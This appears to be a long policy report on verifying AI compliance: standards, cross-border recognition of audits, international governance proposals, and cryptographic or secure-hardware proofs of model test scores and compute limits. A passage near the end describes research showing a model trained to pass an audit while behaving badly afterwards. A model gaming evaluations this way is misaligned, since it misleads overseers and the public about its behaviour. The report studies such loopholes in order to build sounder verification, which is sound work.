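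A more basic objection is that some technical choices are value judgments. Suppose a standard for hiring software has to limit how much less accurate the software may be for women than for men. Unelected experts settle a question about equality if the committee picks the number, and companies settle it if the committee leaves the choice to each provider. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in product safety rules might be a new challenge for standards, and said it had asked the standards bodies to work inclusively and bring in expertise on rights. But it says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements, and the acceptable gap in accuracy could easily count as technical content.

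It is probably best for legislators to set the limit and for experts to specify how to measure it. The European consumer group ANEC similarly argues that standardisation should be a technical tool that follows political decisions. Tobacco law divides the work this way, but the choice of measurement can matter as much as the limit. The Dutch foundation objected to the ISO method because smokers cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, and a court in Rotterdam agreed that the method didn't take enough account of this. The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that the foundation couldn't insist on a different method, because it had free access to the standards.

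People who want a better test therefore need influence while the committee is still writing the standard. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by another consumer group, BEUC, calls for stronger rights for civil society and a board to help the Commission check whether drafts comply with EU law. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's proposed law would require standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's Greek summary, *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). Outsiders could then count how many participants came from large AI companies. To find out which participants had argued for a weaker test, they would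 also need the meeting minutes, which Corporate Europe Observatory has asked the Commission to make public.

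## Making a check in one country count in another

Two countries can use the same technical standard and still refuse each other's certificates. A developer that sells one model in several countries may therefore have to prove much the same thing several times. In other industries, governments have found ways to use one another's checks. These arrangements differ in how much the country accepting a check still decides for itself.

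### Four ways to use a foreign check

Under *recognition of results*, a country keeps its own rules but accepts tests or certificates from abroad. For example, a laboratory in Ohio tests a radio against European requirements, and the radio enters the EU without a second test. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that the receiving country recognises only that the foreign laboratory is competent and knows the receiving country's requirements. The two countries' rules can be quite different.

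*Equivalence of rules* goes further, because the receiving country accepts a product that meets the exporting country's rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that countries do this mutually for goods in general only within the EU's internal market and between Australia and New Zealand. A product that is legal to sell in either Australia or New Zealand is legal to sell in the other, unless it is on a list of exceptions. The list includes hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances, which suggests that even close neighbours want their own rules for products where a mistake could be fatal.

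Under *deference*, a legislature lets companies comply with its law by complying with another government's rules. The other government doesn't have to do anything in return.

With *evidence sharing*, each country reaches its own verdict but uses test results, inspection reports or incident data from the others.

| Arrangement | What the countries must already have in common | What a citizen of the receiving country can see |
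|---|---|---|
| Recognition of results | Trust in particular laboratories or certifiers | Her own country's rules and usually a list of recognised bodies, but seldom the test report |
| Equivalence of rules | Similar goals and levels of protection, and trust in each other's enforcement | The foreign rules and any exceptions, but little of how foreign officials enforce them |
| Deference | A rule elsewhere that covers the same duty about as strictly | The clause and the other rule, but perhaps not which companies rely on it |
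| Evidence sharing | Definitions and test methods similar enough to make the results comparable | Her own authority's verdict and the foreign evidence, if somebody publishes them |

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US

In 1998, after four years of negotiation, the EU and the US agreed to recognize each other's results in six areas: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, pleasure boats, medical devices and inspections of drug factories. The agreement's text, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, requires a foreign check to give as much assurance as a country's own procedures. By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, only two of the six parts worked, and these covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected.

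The two were telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility, where manufacturers increasingly relied on international standards. The part on boats worked from 2000 until it lapsed in 2006, after the EU added noise and emissions requirements that the agreement didn't cover. An agreement on AI could easily lapse the same way, since legislatures are still revising their AI laws.

The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the EU and the US couldn't agree on who should check the laboratories. It required OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews. But those authorities forwarded applications from 15 countries with little review, and many were not in English. OSHA rejected some and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. The EU suspended this part in January 2003 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21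 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), although Correia de Brito and colleagues say that neither side ever suspended it. The Council blamed only the US, which seems unfair given the state of the applications.

The EU lets manufacturers of most electrical goods declare their own products safe. OSHA considered allowing this for products that need an outside laboratory's approval but decided against it in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010).

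Drug inspections had a better outcome, but it took two decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first thought it had to study each member state's laws and practices as well as the EU's, and the two sides never finished building confidence in each other. A revised arrangement started in November 2017. By 11 July 2019 the FDA had recognised the authorities of all 28 member states, according to the Belgian medicines agency's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reported that the assessments had taken five years. The FDA did not finish assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

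The agreement probably worked because the FDA could assess each authority separately and recognise it when it was ready. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page lists the recognised authorities with dates. A citizen can look up when the FDA recognised Slovakia's inspectors, but the list doesn't include the FDA's reasons. According to the same page, recognition applies to routine surveillance inspections, but each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Since October 2025, EU regulators may also use the FDA's inspections of factories outside the US, though they don't have to, as GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026) explains.

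Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that these agreements work best in lightly regulated markets, where companies need them least. In heavily regulated markets, countries have to align their rules first. The EU and the US concluded a 2004 agreement on 49 types of ships' equipment fairly easily because both follow the rules of the International Maritime Organization. Frontier AI is closer to medicines than to radios, because failures can be very serious and countries don't yet agree on what to test.

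### Accreditation and bodies outside the EU

A British accreditation mark on a certificate reassures a buyer in Japan only if she has reason to trust the British accreditor. Accreditation bodies therefore assess one another and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equally reliable. Two associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, built the main worldwide arrangements and planned to merge from 2026.

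Anyone can look up which accreditors have joined, but it is harder to find out how strictly they judged one another. The arrangements also don't bind governments. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited Korean certifier might persuade a European customer, but it wouldn't replace any step the AI Act requires.

Article 39 of the AI Act gives some foreign checks legal force. It allows an assessment body outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the body's country. The body must meet the requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This is recognition of results, since the foreign body would check a system against the AI Act, not its own country's law.

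The article will probably matter little at first. Most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own systems, and general-purpose models need no conformity assessment, so a foreign body would have little to do. Similarly, the agreement between the EU and Canada on electromagnetic compatibility became pointless once neither side required an outside certificate. The EU's 1998 agreement with the US has no section on AI.

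### Deference clauses and mappings

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all contain deference clauses, which let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois also requires the federal standard to include outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. Without that condition, a weaker federal law could have replaced the only mandatory audit in the three states. California's clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so it is narrower than the firm's summary suggests.

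These clauses seem to have had no effect so far, because there is no federal frontier AI statute to designate. They also don't cover foreign law, so a developer can't meet Illinois's requirements by showing that it follows the EU's Code of Practice. A legislature could write a clause allowing this.

Deference takes little work, and the state can set the conditions in advance. Its main weakness for the public is that reports may go to a different authority. If California accepted incident reports made to a federal agency, for example, Californians would depend on that agency's rules about what to publish.

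A *mapping*, or crosswalk, is a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. In October 2023, Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST published one between AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. AI Verify combines a checklist of processes with software that tests a system for problems such as unequal treatment of different groups. A company that has completed the checklist can use the mapping to find the parts of the NIST framework that cover the same subjects.

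A mapping between two frameworks has no legal effect, and a match may mean only that both mention the same subject. If one framework requires a company to "test for robustness" and the other requires it to "document robustness", a company that writes a good document but runs no test satisfies only the second. Mappings are still useful to outsiders, because anyone can read both frameworks for free and see where they differ.

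### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions instead of judging foreign companies one by one. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators, then certify countries that adopt the standards in law and show that they can enforce them. Each country's regulator would continue to deal with its own companies.

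Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. International punishment usually fails because each country would rather leave it to the others, so the organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification. A country that didn't impose them would then lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

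If each country inspected its own developers, there would be less risk of foreign inspectors stealing their secrets. Poorer countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. But customs officers can't stop a model at the border as they can a shipment of toys. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need more work.

A harder problem is making the threat believable. If the United States did not qualify, other countries would have to give up most of the best models or abandon the rule. It also isn't obvious what the organisation would certify in the US, since the laws that cover frontier developers there are state laws in three states. The 2023 proposal assumes that leading countries would soon license AI companies, which the US has not done.

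The plan borrows from aviation and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft. It publishes each country's scores in eight areas, such as licensing and accident investigation, and issues a public warning when it finds a "significant safety concern". Governments, not ICAO, ground planes, partly on the basis of its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and publishes the results. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

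The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes full reports on the countries it reviews. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere may then check payments from those countries more closely. FATF reviewers assess whether a country has the right laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. AI reviewers would also need to assess both. New York City's hiring law looks strict on paper, but a reviewer who read only the statute would have missed what the State Comptroller found.

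The public would learn far more about AI regulators from these reviews than it knows now. A report on how often South Korea's ministry inspects developers, and what it does with the results, would help Koreans as well as foreigners. But a country's score doesn't show what one company did, because a developer could cut corners even in a country with excellent oversight, as an airline can.

### Joint tests and international promises

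Government AI institutes have started to share evidence directly. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has held joint testing exercises since late 2024. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, so every team could be sure it had the same version. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. The main purpose was to find out why teams get different results from the same test, which the institutes need to know before one country can rely on another's results. The exercises didn't examine whether any company had met its legal duties.

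The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 gives this network a role in making test results more comparable. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as supporters and says others may still join. A day later, the copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments, including Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy doesn't.

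The declaration's most useful promise for outsiders is to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and create a public repository for them. If the signatories do this, a researcher in Nairobi could compare tests of several models without asking any company for help. But the declaration sets no deadline, and the signatories decide which findings are sensitive.

Other promises are weaker than they sound. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in countries whose authorities have set none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer can keep the promise without changing anything. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents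 would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, because the declaration has no penalties and doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their word.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to "evaluate and verify risks",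 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Secretary-General's call can't bind member states. It would matter if governments negotiated the framework and gave an independent body the right to see evidence and publish findings. The United States has recently preferred a different approach. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

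### Offering an Illinois audit in the EU

Suppose the developer publishes its 2028 Illinois audit, which concludes that the developer substantially complied with the state's law. The developer then offers the audit to the EU's AI Office as evidence about a model that poses systemic risk. Cooley groups the Illinois audits with the EU's conformity assessments and platform audits as part of one trend towards outside verification. Their results aren't interchangeable, though, even if their purposes are similar. The table compares the audit with the developer's duties under the AI Act and the Code of Practice.

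| EU duty | What the Illinois audit may show | What transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Whether the developer ran the tests in its framework, and any material deviations | The facts, but not a verdict on whether the tests were good enough |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Whether it assessed and reduced catastrophic risks as promised | Part; the Code also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the Illinois scenarios |
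| Protect the model from theft | Whether it secured unreleased model weights as promised | Much of the evidence about the weights |
| Make named people responsible for managing risk | How good its internal controls are, and whether senior staff have real power | Most of the evidence |
| Report serious incidents | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Keep technical documentation | At most, that the auditor read some of it | Nothing; the AI Office would need the documents |
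| Publish a training summary and adopt a copyright policy | Nothing | Nothing |

No agreement requires the AI Office to accept the audit, so the audit can only be evidence. The auditor's conclusion that the developer "substantially complied" is the least useful part, because it refers to Illinois law and to a framework the developer wrote. Specific facts are more useful. For example, if the auditor reran a biological weapons test on a dated version of the model and published the result, the meaning of that result wouldn't depend on Illinois law or the developer's framework.

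An audit that finds a problem is also more useful in another country than one that finds none. If the auditor found that the developer skipped a test it had described to the AI Office, European officials would have a reason to investigate, regardless of the verdict under Illinois law. A clean audit would be much weaker evidence of compliance in the EU, because the auditor never checked several of the EU duties.

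The Code requires a model report before the model reaches the market, but the yearly audit may arrive many months afterwards. The audit might also leave out a model that the EU covers, because the EU's threshold for computing power is lower. The public copy also has redactions. The AI Office can demand more information from the developer, but the public can see only what the developer has published.

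### How reliability falls along a chain

To rely on this audit, the citizen in Brussels has to trust four things:

1. The auditor was competent and independent.
2. The auditor's findings were correct.
3. The redacted report gives a fair account of them.
4. The model on sale in Europe is the one the auditor examined.

Suppose each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With eight such claims, it would be about 66%. To reach 95% overall with four claims, each would need about a 98.7% chance of being true. The 81% is the chance that the whole chain of reasons for believing the developer complied is sound. It isn't the chance that the developer complied, since a developer may have complied even if its auditor was incompetent.

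The links are unlikely to be independent, because an auditor who is too close to the developer is more likely both to reach wrong findings and to accept misleading redactions. If each link holds 95% of the time, the whole chain would hold between 80% of the time, if the failures never overlapped, and 95%, if they all happened together. The figure that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case, as long as 95% is right for each link. Nobody has measured these rates for AI auditors, and 95% may be too high.

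Assuming that authorities make independent mistakes is much more dangerous when several countries are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, because a model that five countries have approved may have been properly examined only once. Suppose two authorities each miss 5% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss a given breach only 0.25% of the time. But if both rely on the same falsified test logs, they could both miss it up to 5% of the time, in which case the second check would add nothing.

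### Repeated checks or the weakest checker

Repeating checks costs money. ECIPE, a think tank that favours freer trade, argues for a new EU–US agreement on testing machinery and electrical equipment. EU–US trade in these goods was worth $192 billion in 2022, so a saving of even 1% would be almost $2 billion. But Correia de Brito and colleagues found that most of the cost of such trade barriers comes from differences between the rules, which remain even when countries accept each other's test results. An AI developer would still have to meet both Illinois's and the EU's rules even if each accepted the other's auditors.

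The largest developers could afford some repeated checks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that basic audits in ten countries would cost $3 million to $6 million, about 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The shortage of skilled evaluators is a stronger reason to avoid repetition, since a team that repeats one test in ten countries has less time to run new ones. Each additional team with deep access also increases the risk that secrets or dangerous findings will leak.

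A company that can choose among checkers has a reason to choose the most lenient. If ten countries accept one another's audits and nine are strict, a developer with something to hide will hire its auditor in the tenth. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of consumer groups, warned in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that looser oversight makes it easier for industry to evade rules. It also objected to giving a regulator's duties to private bodies in another country, and feared that agreements would make it harder for either side to improve its rules. The EU did tighten its rules on boats, but doing so ended the part of the agreement that covered them.

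For frontier AI, sharing evidence seems the best arrangement for now. Authorities could use foreign test results and audits to reach their own conclusions, which would avoid much of the duplicated work. Full recognition of results would suit narrow questions with an agreed method, such as whether a system marks the images it generates. In either case, the receiving authority should be able to assess the foreign checker, rerun a sample of its tests and stop relying on it if its work is poor. It should also publish which foreign findings it relied on, so that its citizens can tell whether it examined the system itself or only approved another country's findings.

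## Proving compliance with cryptography and secure hardware

An authority that relies on a foreign audit still has to trust somebody who saw the company's records. Cryptography can sometimes remove that need, because it lets a company prove a fact about a model without showing anyone the model. Voters want something similar from elections, where anyone should be able to check the count without seeing how other people voted.

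### Checking a count without seeing the votes

In Helios, an online voting system from 2008, the voter's browser encrypts her vote and gives her a short code for the encrypted ballot. The election's website lists all the encrypted ballots, so she can check that hers is there. Anyone can combine the ballots into an encrypted total without decrypting them. Trustees who each hold part of the key then decrypt only the total and publish a mathematical proof that they did so correctly.

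The voter can also test her browser before casting a ballot. She can make it reveal how it encrypted her choice, check this on another device, then throw the ballot away and start again. Malicious software can't predict which ballots voters will test, so if enough voters do this, someone will probably catch it changing votes.

These systems can still fail in practice. The International Association for Cryptologic Research uses Helios for its own elections, and in 2025 it had to repeat one because a trustee had lost part of the key needed to decrypt the total. The failure was obvious, though, and didn't produce a false result.

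An AI developer can keep its model's weights secret and publish a test score, just as election officials keep ballots secret and publish the vote count.

### Fixing the version and the date

A *hash function*, H, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Before testing, the developer publishes a *commitment*, c = H(w, r), where w is the weights and r is a long random number. The developer can later show w and r to an auditor, who recomputes c. If the developer has changed the weights, the strings won't match. The random number prevents anyone with a stolen copy of the weights from using c to confirm that the copy is genuine.

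A developer could cheat by publishing commitments to ten versions and later revealing only the one that did well. When it publishes the commitment, it should therefore have to name the version it intends to release.

A *public append-only log* shows when a developer recorded a document. Web browsers already rely on such logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. Altering or removing any entry changes that final string. A checker needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular document is in a log of a million entries. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could show different logs to different people, so independent monitors have to compare the final strings they receive.

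Developers could also log their safety frameworks and system cards, so outsiders would no longer have to save dated copies themselves. But a log shows only that a document existed by a certain date, not that its contents are true.

### Proving the score

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer can convince anyone that it knows some w and r for which

c = H(w, r) and Score(w, D) ≥ t,

without revealing w or r. D is the set of test questions, t is the pass mark, and Score is a public program that runs the model on the questions and marks the answers.

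Running a model is mostly a long series of additions and multiplications. The developer commits to every intermediate number, and the proof system encodes these numbers as polynomials that are equal only if each step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a checker who compares them at one random point out of N has at most a d/N chance of missing a difference. With a degree of one million and N = 2¹²⁴, roughly the size *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses for most of these random choices, that chance is less than 1 in 10³¹. The checker can therefore make a few random comparisons instead of rerunning the whole model. The random points come from hashing the developer's own commitments, so the developer can't pick points where the polynomials happen to agree. Extra random values stop the comparisons from revealing the weights.

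*Secure hardware* offers a faster method. A chip with a protected area hashes the program it loads and uses a key stored inside the chip to sign a statement, called an attestation, that this program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output. The developer can send in encrypted weights and an evaluator can send in encrypted questions without revealing them to each other.

As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, this method requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, including its keys, its firmware and its defences against attackers who infer secrets from things like power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip lists sophisticated physical attacks among the threats its protection doesn't cover. This gap is serious when the chip sits in the developer's own data centre, because the developer is the party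 whose honesty is in question. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server systems in an attack named TEE.fail.

### The example claim in symbols

Suppose the developer wants to prove that it tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release. It agrees on a test program with a government institute, and the model passes if it refuses at least 97% of requests for dangerous help, so t = 0.97. (For a test of how well the model performs dangerous tasks when it does not refuse, lower scores are better, and the proof would show that the score was at most t.) The developer and the institute could proceed as follows.

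1. The developer logs c and names it as the version it will release.
2. The institute writes the questions, D, logs a hash of them and gives them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the test and logs a proof that Score(w, D) ≥ 0.97. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the proof can refer to their hash.
4. After release, the developer proves on request that the weights in c produced a particular answer.

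In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed the last step, in which users challenge a provider to show that the model answering them is the one with the proven score.

| Question about the claim | What the scheme proves | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | The test used the weights in c | Filters, tools and hidden instructions around the model don't change the result |
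| Which tests? | The agreed program ran on D | The test was adequate |
| When? | The developer fixed the weights before it received D, and logged the proof before the public release | Staff weren't already using the model; nobody leaked D |
| What results? | The model scored at least 97% | The developer didn't train the model on D |
| What threshold? | The pass mark was 97% | 97% is high enough |
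| Is the released model the tested one? | Yes, for each answer the developer proves | It is also the one behind the other answers |

If the institute writes D after the developer has fixed the weights, this order comes close to proving that the developer didn't train the model on D, although the developer may have trained it on very similar questions. The order doesn't ensure that the test is adequate, because the proof will be just as valid if D leaves out the most dangerous requests.

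If the developer uses secure hardware for the third step, people must also trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. If the developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, they must instead assume that the proof's mathematics is secure and that the software implements it correctly.

### What recent systems can prove

South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models. Zero-knowledge proofs are now feasible for large ones too, although *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described them as infeasible as late as February 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with academic and industry partners. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

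Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100 chip. A 1,024-token request produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, which is still 70 to 95 times the chip time needed to run the model normally.

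At this speed, one chip could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling a 1,024-token request, in about 2.6 hours. Multiple choice suits FlashProve because its default proof covers only one token of the answer, as Solberg explains. An optional setting covers every token but applies a looser standard. Both fall far short of covering a test in which an AI agent spends hours trying to break into a network and generates millions of tokens. For now, developers can most easily prove results on multiple-choice tests, which reveal the least about dangerous capabilities.

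Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including how the model chose each word and where it stopped. On one chip, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for models that anyone can download. Outsiders can already test those models themselves, but a proof would save them the cost of doing so.

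A deeper limitation of FlashProve and Sable is that both prove the behaviour of an integer version of the model. Companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, and the rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Sable's integer version gave the same most likely next token as the original Qwen2.5-32B only 86.3% of the time. Integer versions of the newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A multiple-choice result probably carries over from the integer version to the original, but small differences could add up over a long task.

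Solberg's method gives an exact result, but for an integer version of the model, which most companies don't serve. A developer could avoid this problem by serving that version to customers. Song instead proposes checking random samples of the original computation, with an allowance for rounding. This gives an approximate result for the model that companies do serve. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. A stricter threshold is possible, but it requires more samples and more computation. Song has so far produced a full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds.

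Some systems certify a model's fairness by showing, without revealing the model, that it treats similar people similarly. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) shows that rounding errors can also make these certificates wrong, even when the cryptography is sound. The paper's replacement system accounts for the errors and is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system. It handles simpler networks than a chatbot's, but many lenders and employers may be using these simpler models.

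Attested audits take much less computing time. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran standard safety benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 inside secure hardware. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines attestations from H100 chips with occasional zero-knowledge checks. In simulations, the method ran at 99% of normal speed and added seven cents per query. Attestation is therefore more practical for long tests, as long as someone other than the developer controls the chips.

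Proofs about training are less advanced. A developer might want to prove that it trained a model only on declared data, or that it used less computing power than a legal threshold. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses challenges of 512 tokens each. Proving each challenge took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, proving every token in a training run of ten trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years on the same hardware. Checkers can therefore test only a tiny sample, so they might miss a small amount of forbidden data.

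### Verifying limits on computing power

Laws in the EU and the US already use computing power to determine which developers they cover, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that enforcement depends on self-reporting. Relying on self-reporting would be a bigger problem under a treaty, because governments would have a strong reason to suspect one another of cheating. Such a treaty has become a more practical question since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities.

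In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international limits. They divide the task into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two feasible with enough political will. Inspectors can shut down a monitored building if all else fails, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second,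 a centre of that size could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. A government could therefore hide a training run that today's laws treat as frontier AI. Hiding one will get easier if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. The table shows five of them.

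| Mechanism | What limits it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Misses computers that a developer owns itself | Ready now |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | 95% accurate when operators cooperate; researchers haven't systematically tested it against evasion | Ready now with cooperation, otherwise near-term |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing by itself | Ready now for rough detection |
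| Identity checks on cloud customers | A customer can split its work among several providers | Near-term |
| Counters on chips that record how much they compute | No working prototype designed for this purpose | Needs research: 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counters and proofs of training, are the least mature. By the time they are ready, chip production may have spread to more companies and become harder to control.

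Governments could start with equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that inspectors can check it later. Two countries could use it without trusting each other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also starts with network recordings, which inspectors would examine on computers with no outside connection. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. Starting with recordings seems sensible for now, since they can cover a whole data centre, while current proofs cover only short pieces of work.

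A treaty might also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which needs far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying such a restriction, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Many of these depend more on people than on cryptography. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human oversight, proofs and monitored infrastructure as complementary.

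Most of these plans would give evidence to governments or inspectors, and citizens would see only what those bodies chose to publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes giving the public more information by having companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to each kind of work. In its example, slowing down means cutting the share spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Someone would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and a company could label such research as safety work.

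### "Don't Trust the Process"

To build any of these systems, researchers have to turn a question like "Did the developer behave responsibly?" into one that a computer can answer. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) that this step rests on assumptions that researchers seldom examine. They say the resulting errors leave loopholes for dishonest developers, and that people then trust the process more than they should.

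*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer could engineer its training data so that a model passed an audit and then behaved badly afterwards. The model scored over 99% on the audit questions and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. Every statement in the certificate would have been true, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a description of the model's normal behaviour.

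One reply is to require a stronger certificate. Luck and colleagues define one whose result must also hold for fresh questions of the same kind, and they give a method that they prove meets the definition. Writing D after the developer has fixed the weights follows similar reasoning. This approach addresses Luck and colleagues' own example but only part of the wider critique, because an attacker won't choose requests that resemble the test.

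Another reply is that a proof can be useful without establishing everything. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) accepts that cryptography protects a record's integrity without guaranteeing its truthfulness, but argues that it lets people prove a claim false instead of merely disputing it. For example, if a developer says that all its customers use the tested model but can't prove that this model produced an answer a customer received, it will have to explain why.

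A company may have good reasons to refuse verification, despite the claim in the title of the essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. It might not want to pay 70 times the normal computing cost, or it might think the test is a bad one. Refusal will become more suspicious as proofs get cheaper, provided independent experts consider the test worth running.

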